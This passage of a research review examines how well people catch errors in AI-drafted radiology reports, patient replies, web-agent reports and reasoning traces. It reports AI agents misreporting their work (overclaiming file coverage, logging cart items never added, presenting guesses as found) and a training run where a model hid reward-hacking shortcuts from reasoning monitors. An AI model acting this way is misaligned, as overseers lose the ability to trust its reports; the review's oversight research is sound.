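In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) planted errors in whole draft reports, whereas the experiments on mammograms used marks and ratings. Three readers reported 20 chest CT scans, starting from either the usual template of normal findings or a draft in which GPT-4 had adapted that template to the patient. In half of the cases, the researchers had GPT-4 introduce one to three errors into the draft.

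The median time per report fell from 573 seconds to 435 with the AI drafts. A radiologist who checked the signed reports found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report in those that began as AI drafts and 0.38 in the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Those averages come to about eight errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. If half of the 30 drafts were faulty, they contained at least 15 planted errors, so the readers seem to have removed at least about half of them. This holds only if the planted errors were serious enough for the checker to count, and the researchers did not trace which of the final errors came from the drafts. The pilot's sample was tiny, and four of its seven authors worked for a radiology AI company.

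The drafts also helped readers catch invented findings more than omitted ones. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, true or false. An invented lung nodule would therefore stand out, and a reader could check the scan for it. If the draft left out a real nodule, the template's sentence saying the lungs were normal would remain, without highlighting.

Doctors caught fewer errors in drafted replies to patients. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, four of the 18 drafts contained errors, and doctors missed two thirds of these faulty drafts. PcMED Project reports that each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe to use, and 80% agreed that they reduced mental workload.

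The better result in radiology cannot be credited to the template, because the tasks and the planted errors also differed. The radiologists had to look at a scan to do the task at all, while a doctor answering a message can send a fluent reply without opening the chart. Biro and colleagues also had no group that wrote replies from scratch, so their experiment cannot show whether patients would have received fewer wrong answers without the AI.

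### Drafts in daily use

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, followed radiologists in a group of 12 American hospitals who could start from an AI-written draft. The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays reported with drafts against 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported earlier. Average time fell from 189 seconds to 160. Radiologists who did not use the drafts got no faster over the same months, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation.

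Other radiologists then rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had begun as drafts, and found no difference in clinical quality. Radiologists later added a correction to 17 of the reports that began as drafts and 16 of the earlier ones. Their edits amounted to about 31% of the draft's words for a typical chest X-ray and about 63% for other X-rays, so they were not simply signing what they received, though much of the editing may have been rewording.

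These results are reassuring about average quality but are weak evidence about rare, serious mistakes. If drafts led to a dangerous error in one report in 200, the 400 rated reports that used them would include about two such errors. Reports are also corrected later only if somebody notices that they were wrong. The study was not randomised, and radiologists could choose when to use the drafts, so they may have avoided them for difficult cases.

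The AI sometimes left out important findings. In a separate part of the study, 33 X-rays showed an unexpected pneumothorax that led to a call to the patient's doctors, and the AI failed to flag nine of them. Most of the nine were small or uncertain. The researchers used the radiologists' final reports as the reference, so the count excludes any pneumothorax that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

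Drafts may help junior doctors more. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists independently reported on each patient, one of them starting from an AI draft. Reports that started from a draft averaged 4.36 for quality, and the others averaged 4.12. Both radiologists saw the same patients, so differences between cases cannot explain the gap. But the average again combines good and bad drafts, and a senior radiologist still revised every report before the hospital used it.

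Saving time can conflict with careful review. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* tested an AI that suggested parts of a report for three radiologists to accept, change or reject. Writing time fell by 7.8% overall, which could be due to chance, and by up to 27% for those who accepted most of the suggestions. A department that rewards speed would therefore also reward radiologists for accepting the AI's suggestions.

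Studies have found little evidence of the promised time savings when AI drafts replies to patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 real replies. Doctors with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. They tended to keep the pleasantries and make substantive changes to the rest, which suggests more careful review than in the simulation by Biro and colleagues. Researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors concluded that editing an AI's reply may take longer than writing one, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). If the extra time goes into checking, hospitals should count it as part of oversight when they decide whether drafts are worthwhile.

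### Separating structure from prefilling

The Aachen sessions tested three of the four possible combinations of format and first author:

| | Free text | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Reader writes the report | Kappa 0.58, 88 s | Kappa 0.60, 37 s |
| AI writes first, reader corrects | Not tested | Kappa 0.71, 25 s |

Comparing the cells in the top row shows the effect of structure when people write their own reports, and comparing those in the template column shows the effect of prefilling, which the pilot with CT drafts also measured. To learn whether a template helps an overseer catch an AI's mistakes, researchers would have to compare the two cells in the bottom row, with the same errors in both. None of the studies above did so. Biro and colleagues used only free-text drafts, and the Milan and British experiments had no reports to correct.

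A template makes it easier to check a report field by field than free text does. In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) had AI models convert 49 free-text ultrasound reports into a form with 185 fields. The best model, which was small enough to run on a personal computer, got 86.0% of the fields right, or about 26 wrong per report. A research assistant got 98.4% right, or about three wrong per report. Larger models may well do better, but the kind of error matters as much as the number of errors.

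The model handled dates and measurements well, and software could detect many of its mistakes in them, such as a wrong format. It did worse at interpreting a "no" or matching a medical term to a category, and its wrong entries there looked just like right ones. Li and colleagues suggest that software check the mechanical fields and people check the interpretive ones, with each entry linked to the sentence it came from. They did not test whether the links help reviewers catch more errors.

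Several other comparisons are missing. One is between a prefilled "none" and a blank line. The British readers missed more cancers when the software left an area unmarked, and an explicit "none" might reassure a doctor even more, while a blank would at least make her decide. Another is between a form prefilled with the AI's answers and an empty form with the same answers beside it, where the doctor must enter each one herself. A third would give doctors the same faulty draft, labelled as the work of either an AI or a trainee. Senior radiologists have always corrected trainees' drafts, and if they miss as many errors in those, the problem is more with reviewing drafts than with trusting machines.

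An experiment on the bottom row would not need to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 60% to 45%, researchers would need about 170 reviews of faulty reports in each format. Twenty doctors could supply these if each reviewed nine faulty reports per format, mixed in among correct ones. The experiment would actually need somewhat more reviews, because one doctor's reviews tend to resemble each other. Pesapane's team collected 180 readings with wrong advice in each order from six radiologists.

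## Structured reports from an AI agent: three user studies

Outside medicine, researchers have directly tested whether a structured report helps people check an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps and then reports the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

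One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family has two adults and two children, aged five and two, and visits four times a year. The sum is simple:

**saving = 4 × cost of one day's tickets − cost of the annual passes**

The agent has to find the prices, though, and any error in a ticket price is multiplied by four. If its price per child is $5 too low, its estimate of the saving will be $20 too low.

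### The ordinary trace

Magentic-UI displays a trace, a record of the steps it has taken. The trace begins with the task and the agent's plan, then describes each action, such as opening a page or clicking a button. It also summarizes groups of actions and ends with the final answer. Browser screenshots appear beside the text, and the reader can open them by clicking on an action.

The trace lists events in order, so a ticket price the agent guessed may appear among dozens of routine clicks. Participants in the first study found the text long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

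They ran the aquarium task alongside two others, and could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser at any time. Even so, ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. The agent had made several assumptions that few people noticed:

| What the agent assumed | Who noticed |
|---|---|
| A price for the child's ticket, which it estimated in six attempts after failing to find it | Three people, none of whom reached the right answer |
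| A date for the visits, although prices differed from day to day | Three people, who variously wanted the average, highest or weekend price |
| That the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay different prices | Two people, one because the agent asked and one who happened to be watching |

An answer that used the agent's default date or residency counted as right unless the participant had asked for something else, so more attempts might have failed under a stricter standard. The agent's assumption about residency depended on the website. On the aquarium's site, which has a box for residents to tick, the agent assumed that the family were not residents. On the Seattle Children's Museum's site, which lists all its prices on one page, it assumed that the same family lived in Washington.

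Participants who noticed a problem did not always correct it. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust the agent anyway.

### Three forms of report

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter reports. On the aquarium task, they might look like this:

| Form | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, as boxes joined by arrows | Find ticket prices → find pass prices → multiply by four visits → compare |
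| Cited summary | A short text explaining the answer, with underlined phrases that open screenshots | "The family would save money with annual passes, based on the ticket prices and pass prices listed online." |
| Requirements and assumptions | A checklist of what must be true for the answer to be right, then a list of choices the agent made | ☑ Prices cover two adults and two children. ☑ Four visits. Assumption: the family lives outside Washington |

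The requirements follow from the question, so they can be written before the agent starts. The assumptions emerge only as the agent works and meets choices the user did not foresee. A field for assumptions would have shown the residency question to everyone who checked the aquarium answer.

The researchers wrote these reports by hand. Participants imagined that they had given the agent a task and come back to find it finished, then judged whether its answer was correct. They could also open the full trace. Each form came with three tasks, of which the agent had got two wrong and one right.

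| | Flowchart | Cited summary | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on wrong answers | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Correct verdicts on right answers | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time per review | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

The form with requirements and assumptions did best when the agent's answer was wrong, but it took over two minutes longer than the others. Participants spent some of that time on the full trace, which they consulted eight times with this form, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited summary. The form may have helped partly by prompting people to return to the evidence.

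The detection rates are hard to compare because the tasks and scoring differed between forms. With the flowchart, participants judged an answer about family hikes in Yellowstone and a link to an old version of the dog genome. With the requirements form, they judged two searches for gyms, one of which had wrongly found none near a park in Manhattan. That answer may have looked suspicious in any format. The researchers accepted a reply of insufficient information for both wrong answers in the cited summary, but for only one of the two in each other form. The best and worst forms were also only six verdicts apart, a gap that chance could explain.

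Participants who approved a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because "find ticket prices" is a sensible step even if the agent found the wrong prices. One participant ranked the requirements form first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other formats gave an impression of confidence "when there really wasn't any".

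### The controlled comparison

The third study compared a combined design with the ordinary trace, using twelve new participants. The new report kept the trace and added requirements, assumptions and a short cited summary. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Clicking any of these took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot, with the key passage highlighted.

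Each person reviewed four answers with the new report and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and paired each task set with both designs across participants, which removes the main flaw of the second study. Participants had about five minutes per task and could search the web. They judged each answer right or wrong and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

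The published averages allow a fuller breakdown than the overall accuracy figures, which were 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new report:

| | Ordinary trace | New report |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time, all reviews | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
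| Confidence when approving a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when approving a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The detection rate was 54% with both designs, so the new report did not reduce the number of escaped errors. The whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms.

More worryingly, people who approved a wrong answer with the new report were about as confident as people who approved a right one, whereas with the ordinary trace they were much less confident. An organisation using the ordinary trace could catch some errors by sending low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer, but with the new report, low confidence would do little to identify wrong answers.

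### Effect sizes and twelve people

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report their results as effect sizes, which compare a difference between two averages with how much individual results vary:

**effect size = difference between averages ÷ standard deviation**

When people missed an error, their confidence was 1.18 points higher with the new report. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of individual ratings, about 1.35, gives an effect size of 0.88, or 0.85 after a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.

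When people found an error, they took less time with the new report than with the ordinary trace (effect size −0.65). If times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen review with the new report would be quicker than one with the ordinary trace about two thirds of the time. The effect size for accuracy was 0.18, which amounts to 37 correct verdicts out of 48 instead of 35.

All three estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time effect runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are consistent with either a large time saving or none. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94. Only the interval for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, excludes zero, and it barely does. The calculation also treats every review as independent, although the same people supplied several.

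Another weakness of the time saving is that it counts only reviews in which people caught the error, so it may compare the two designs on different people and tasks. Across all reviews, the new report saved just 12 seconds.

The twelve participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with a carefully made report in front of them. That many misses would be very unlikely if such reports made errors obvious, so the study is large enough to show that a problem exists. But it is too small to show that the two designs are equally good. With 24 wrong answers per design, the true detection rate could be more than 25 percentage points higher or lower with the new report.

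The setting may also have hidden a difference between the designs. Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which works equally well with either design, and several said they would not go to such trouble in everyday life. The agent ran on GPT-5, and newer models may make fewer but subtler mistakes.

### Ticks based on the agent's own account

Part of the false confidence may come from how the researchers assigned green ticks. They ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace included a claim that it had been met, even if the claim was false. This was realistic, since software that filled in the form automatically would often have only the trace to work from. But it meant that a wrong answer could appear with a column of green ticks.

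In the first study, a participant ordering a pizza through the agent added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed all three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A form based on that log would have "all items in the cart" ticked.

Suppose the agent ran the same order twice and wrote identical logs, but put three items in the cart one time and two the other. Reports drawn from those logs would also be identical. No choice of fields or layout could help a reader tell the orders apart, because the logs don't record the difference. The same problem arises if the agent guesses a child's ticket price but logs it as found. A good form can move the guess to the top of the page only if it is labeled as a guess in the log. Otherwise, the form will mark the price as confirmed.

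Participants in the third study could still open screenshots, which come from the browser rather than the agent's description. They often used the screenshots to check the parts that were easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant disliked the ticks because they made the system seem "100% confident". The researchers suspect that false ticks raised confidence, but did not test a version without ticks.

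### What an independent check adds

Agents often misreport their own work, even when the user asks about it directly. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve AI models sets of files to review and asked them to state how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent read none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. In 80.4% of those runs, its report either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. A required "files reviewed" field would therefore often have contained a false entry.

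Software can catch this kind of false entry by comparing the report with an automatic log of which files the agent opened. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations with coding agents and found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They then built a detector that compares each claim with the record of the agent's work. Measured against human annotators' verdicts, it scored 93% on macro-F1, which gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight.

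But a log can accurately record what the agent did and still be misleading about the world. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes an archive search that returned at most 20 documents. For 1920, it reported "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. An agent that gives 20 as the total is accurately repeating the search result, so a checker who compares the answer with the log will find no discrepancy.

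Jeffries tested AI models as checkers on 46 false answers of this type, with two verdicts on each. When asked whether the answer was correct, models that saw only the search tool's output accepted it in 90 of 92 verdicts, while models that also received the missing facts never accepted it. When asked only whether the answer was "supported", models with the missing facts still accepted it in 56 of 92 verdicts. A useful check therefore needs information from outside the agent's record and a question about whether the answer is true.

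An independent check of the pizza order would open the cart and count the items. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that works this way, reading the state of the computer after the agent finishes. In one case, a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two other verification methods approved the run, but this verifier found the extra clips in the device's media store.

For the aquarium, the check would look up the ticket prices again on the official site and compare them with the agent's figures. It could catch the child's price that the agent guessed, but it could not determine where the family lives or which day they plan to visit. Only the user knows that, so the report would still need the assumptions field. The report could also mark some requirements "confirmed by a separate check" and others "according to the agent", so that a reader with five minutes would know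 which ones to focus on.

### Later and larger studies

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a different interface and also found faster reviews and more confidence, with no clear gain in accuracy. Its 14 participants checked eight answers from web agents, half of them wrong. One task, finding the price of passes to the Seattle Children's Museum, also appeared in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' later studies. In both conditions, participants saw the answer with links to its sources and could view the agent's full trace. In one condition, they also saw the few web pages that the agent had relied on, live and with its search settings restored.

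People who reached a correct answer took an average of 130 seconds with the live pages and 168 without them, a statistically significant difference. Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale with the live pages. When the agent was wrong, participants gave the right answer in 19 of 28 reviews with the live pages and 17 of 28 without them. The live pages let people check the agent's account against an independent source, but some participants only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps. Together, the two studies have only 52 reviews of wrong answers per design, so both could have missed a real improvement in error detection.

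A study of 20 people contradicts the poor result for flowcharts. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned an agent's completed work into a diagram whose steps users could open and rerun. In 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram, participants correctly judged whether the task had succeeded, compared with 7 of 23 without it. The difference was statistically significant.

The type of error probably explains much of the disagreement. In two of the four tasks, the mistake changed the shape of the diagram. For example, the agent should have saved non-fiction books to a third spreadsheet, but the diagram had no branch for it. On those two tasks, correct judgements rose from 5 of 12 to 10 of 11. In the other two, the diagram offered weaker clues or almost none. For example, a diagram of the aquarium task would look normal even if it contained a guessed price. On these tasks,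 correct judgements rose only from 2 of 11 to 5 of 12.

Every run in that study contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have had a perfect score, and we don't know whether the diagram also caused false alarms. How participants used the diagram seems to have mattered. Those who compared different sources, such as the instructions and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10. Careful people may be more likely to cross-check, which could explain some of the gap.

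*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies with 36 participants, included something similar to a green tick but did not compare report formats. Participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent, and some of the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 defects. For 34 of the 43 defects they did not fix, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

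After the first round of tasks, the participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round, although practice may account for some of the increase. Their confidence barely changed. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The time needed to repair code explains part of the difference, but a report that leads people to decide sooner may also cut short the search that would have found the error.

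## Reasoning steps, confidence and evidence as parts of an AI answer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested agent reports that combined several fields, including lists of requirements and assumptions, so we can't tell which field helped readers and which made them overconfident. Three other papers looked more closely at the parts of an AI answer: its reasoning steps, its stated confidence, the evidence behind it and suggestions for checking it. The dosing form has fields for the first three.

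### School mathematics

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 undergraduates to check solutions to mathematics problems written for schoolchildren. One problem asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. Anyone who can convert inches to feet can check every step of a solution without further information.

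The researchers took solutions with known errors, such as a wrong unit conversion or a missing step, and showed the same content in four formats. Each student used one format to judge ten solutions, with no time limit, and named the faulty step in any solution they rejected.

| Format | Correct judgements | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
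| Text in highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. They were also faster on average, but the differences in time between any two formats could be due to chance. (The overall test result that Zhou and colleagues print for time is identical to the one for accuracy, which is probably a copying mistake.)

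Nine of the ten solutions that each student saw were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group, so a format could have raised the score just by making students more suspicious. Students with plain text judged 7.35 solutions correctly on average, including at most one correct solution, so they caught between 71% and 82% of the wrong ones. With the diagram, the range is 84% to 95%, so that group had a higher detection rate however they treated the correct solution. The ranges for the other two formats overlap with that of plain text. But students also had to identify the faulty step among four to seven steps, and indiscriminate suspicion would not help them do that.

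The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. Each format had about 31 students, and so only about 31 judgements of a correct solution. The researchers wanted every student to see all nine types of error, and thought that adding nine correct solutions would tire them. They could have spread the types of error across students instead. The students also saw mostly wrong solutions, whereas an overseer of a good AI system might see one wrong recommendation in twenty and have much less reason to be suspicious.

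Besides their structure, the new formats shared several features that plain text lacked. They put the problem and the explanation side by side, summarised the given numbers, used one colour for each quantity throughout, and had buttons for moving through the solution. Highlighted text, code and a diagram are very different structures, yet the differences in accuracy among them could be due to chance. Even the version that kept ordinary prose scored seven points higher than plain text. The shared features may therefore account for much of the improvement. A reader can easily spot a wrong number when the right one is beside it in the same colour. A dosing report could similarly show the latest weight in the patient's chart next to the weight the AI used.

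### Evidence with and without the verdict

Checking a fact is harder, because the text alone seldom shows whether it is true. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether sentences from answers by Google's chatbot were accurate. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, states that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae.

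The Google DeepMind researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. Software confirms that each quotation matches the search results word for word. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

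Across 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and unaided people 75.1%. But it was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, and people did better on those. Using the majority verdict of several people for these sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The main experiment concerned these 280 hard sentences, which are the kind a hospital or company would most want a person to review. The researchers assigned separate groups, with about 72 people in each, to ten conditions. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Three of the conditions show the main pattern:

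| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45%* | 69.8% |

*Calculated from the other two figures in the row.

The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people most when they were right and hurt their performance most when they were wrong. The quotations alone helped people when the AI was right and did not hurt their performance when it was wrong. Quotations may be useful even when the verdict is wrong, because the AI can find the right page but misread it.

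People who saw only the AI's verdict and a confidence score also did significantly worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong, even though every one of these sentences had a low score. The researchers had also told participants repeatedly that the output could be misleading. In a further test, people who saw the reasoning and verdicts still followed wrong verdicts when offered double pay for getting at least 80% right. The "confidence" field on the dosing form may therefore do little good even when its entry is an accurate "low".

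Hiding the verdict also leads overseers to reject more correct recommendations. If the rates in the table applied to 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, overseers who saw the reasoning and verdicts would miss about 28 wrong recommendations and reject about 133 correct ones. Overseers who saw only the evidence would miss 18 and reject about 197. Both groups would probably do better on easier cases. By the same rates, showing the verdict gives higher average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. An organisation that judged its forms by average accuracy would therefore show the verdict of a good system, even though overseers would miss about 50% more errors than if it were hidden.

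The evidence that people became less accurate when they saw wrong verdicts with the reasoning behind them is stronger than the evidence that showing only quotations improved accuracy overall. The drop was far too large to be due to chance. The gain could more easily be, because it was the only significant improvement among nine comparisons with unaided work (p = 0.023). Every form of assistance also made people slower, and those who saw the quotations were among the slowest.

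The gain disappeared as people got more practice. In a later round with the same pool of participants, unaided people were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, and the quotations made no clear difference. Showing the full output, including confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The effect of practice also weakens the paper's best result, an overall accuracy of 91.3% when people who saw the quotations handled the hard sentences. Jain and colleagues compared this with 89.3% from an earlier, less practised group. When both groups had practice, overall accuracy was 90.5% with the quotations and 90.3% without. Doctors who approve doses every day are probably more like the practised group.

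An overseer must see the AI's verdict before approving it, so a report form can delay showing it but can't omit it. Delaying it did little to help the radiologists in the Milan mammogram experiment, who changed many correct answers after seeing the AI's. Participants in Jain's quotations group never saw the verdict, so their results may be better than a delay would achieve.

### Research questions written by the same AI

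An AI could also suggest what to check. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies of people checking AI answers on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They chose these subjects because few participants would know the answers. Each question had two possible answers. The AI was right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was usually right.

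In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions after a conversation with GPT-3.5, without access to other sources. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but people would have reached 75% by always accepting the AI's original answer. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

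The arguments did seem to help when the AI's original answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. In Jain's experiment, a similar display with a case for each verdict neither made people over-rely on the AI nor improved their accuracy. It was twice as long as any other display, and people may have stopped reading.

Across both groups in the first study, people reached the right answer in 72 (38%) of the 192 cases where the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the AI had supported the right answer during the conversation, so there was no wrong advice to resist. In 40, people worked out the answer by drawing out contradictions or combining several replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work on a model that is consistently wrong.

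The second study gave people more time and better sources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each to answer 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone read a long answer from GPT-4. Half also received a list of research questions from the same model, each with a priority and a reason. One task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4's answer depended on one word meaning "cry" and another meaning "scream". The list gave high priority to looking up both words and low priority to checking for idioms.

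People with the guidance got 73% of the questions right and people without it 74%. Among the first 67 participants, the guidance group did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). The researchers then changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each right answer, and the remaining 39 participants showed no clear difference. Ten other people, working without AI help, also averaged 73%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, though a group of ten is too small to support a firm conclusion.

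The guidance may even have increased false alarms without improving detection. After their research, people with the guidance moved less towards the AI's answer than people without it when the answer was right, but just as far when it was wrong. Poor questions partly explain this, as experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to be useful. However, the experts found at least one useful question for every wrong answer.

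Researching the AI's answer made people more confident in it even when it was wrong, which Recchia and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. People probably treated support for any one of the answer's claims as support for its conclusion. Someone who confirms that a Lojban word means "cry" may feel that they have verified the whole translation. A list of checks makes this mistake easier to make, since each confirmed item feels like progress. A doctor could confirm the patient's age, creatinine and antibiotic, then approve the dose without looking up the patient's weight.

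### Errors on the page and errors outside it

An example from *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the results differ. An AI works out how long ago the Hubble Space Telescope was launched, as of 2025. It gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts correctly, but the telescope was launched in 1990. A reader needs outside information to catch the mistake, however the steps are arranged.

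The dosing recommendation has the same problem. Doctors often estimate a man's kidney clearance with this formula:

**clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine)**

For the man with pneumonia, that is (140 − 70) × 56 ÷ (72 × 1.2), or about 45. A reasoning field that showed this calculation would help a doctor catch an arithmetic error, much as the diagram helped the students. But here the arithmetic is correct and only the weight is out of date, so a doctor who checked the calculation carefully might become more confident in a wrong dose.

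The three papers roughly follow this division. Zhou's students had everything they needed on the page, and better displays raised their accuracy by 7 to 12 percentage points. Jain's fact-checker added outside evidence to the page, and participants gained six points before they had much practice. Recchia's freelancers received only directions for finding evidence, and their accuracy didn't improve. The studies also differed in participants, AI models and the share of wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't prove that the location of the evidence made the difference. Zhou's students could also have solved the problems themselves, whereas a freelancer who finds the right page about surgery may not understand it.

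Overseers' prior knowledge can also make a method look better than it is. Recchia and colleagues re-examined an earlier experiment by Bowman and others, in which people who talked with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. On factual questions, those who continued past the first exchange were less likely to be right. The successful participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the AI when they didn't, a strategy that works only while people know things the model does not.

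Chen and colleagues propose dividing the checking by type of error. Their software uses a logic program to test whether each step follows from earlier ones, and looks up factual claims on the web. When sources conflict or are missing, it flags the claim for a person to check. In interviews, 16 users found the tool helpful, but this does not show how many more errors they would catch with it. In an earlier survey, nine experienced users complained that reasoning traces were long and repetitive, and some already searched the web to check them. The same division would suit a dosing form. Software can redo the calculation and copy the latest weight and its date from the chart, while the doctor decides whether a weight from two years ago is recent enough.

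### Whether the written reasoning is true

All three papers assume that the displayed reasoning is worth checking, but it may not describe how the AI reached its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally encouraged a model to hide part of what it was doing. Developers penalise models for taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. In one training run, the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before its answer.

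Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. To anyone monitoring only the reasoning, the model would have appeared to improve. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs in the solutions, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to about 46.

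Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The affected run was small and contributed to no released model, so the exact percentages may not apply to other systems. At the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, and anyone reading its reasoning would have seen those. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

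A "reason" field in a report template is more exposed to this pressure than the reasoning in Google's run. Developers can leave a model's preliminary reasoning ungraded, but the report is the final output, and they usually train models on how people rate that output. If a grader deducts points when the dosing system admits to using an old weight, the system might learn to look for a newer one. It might also learn to leave out the date, which takes less work and earns the same points. In the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, training on human ratings made wrong answers more convincing without making the model much more accurate.

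A developer who grades a model on how well it fills in a template should therefore separate the entries that software can verify from those it can't. Software can compare "weight 56 kg, recorded two years ago" with the chart, so penalizing a false date is fairly safe. The penalty could still teach the model to write "recent weight" instead of a date that might be wrong, so the field should accept only a number and a date. Software has nothing to check an entry such as "alternatives considered" against, so rewarding thoroughness there only trains the model to make the entry look thorough.

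It is most important not to discourage the model from admitting weaknesses. If it loses points for writing "no recent weight found", it will tend to write this less often, whether or not the charts improve. The developer could instead grade the dose against the correct one and give an honestly reported gap the same credit as a complete field. Software would have to confirm that the gap is real, because otherwise the model could earn credit by reporting gaps without searching the chart.

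## Rules on what must accompany an AI recommendation

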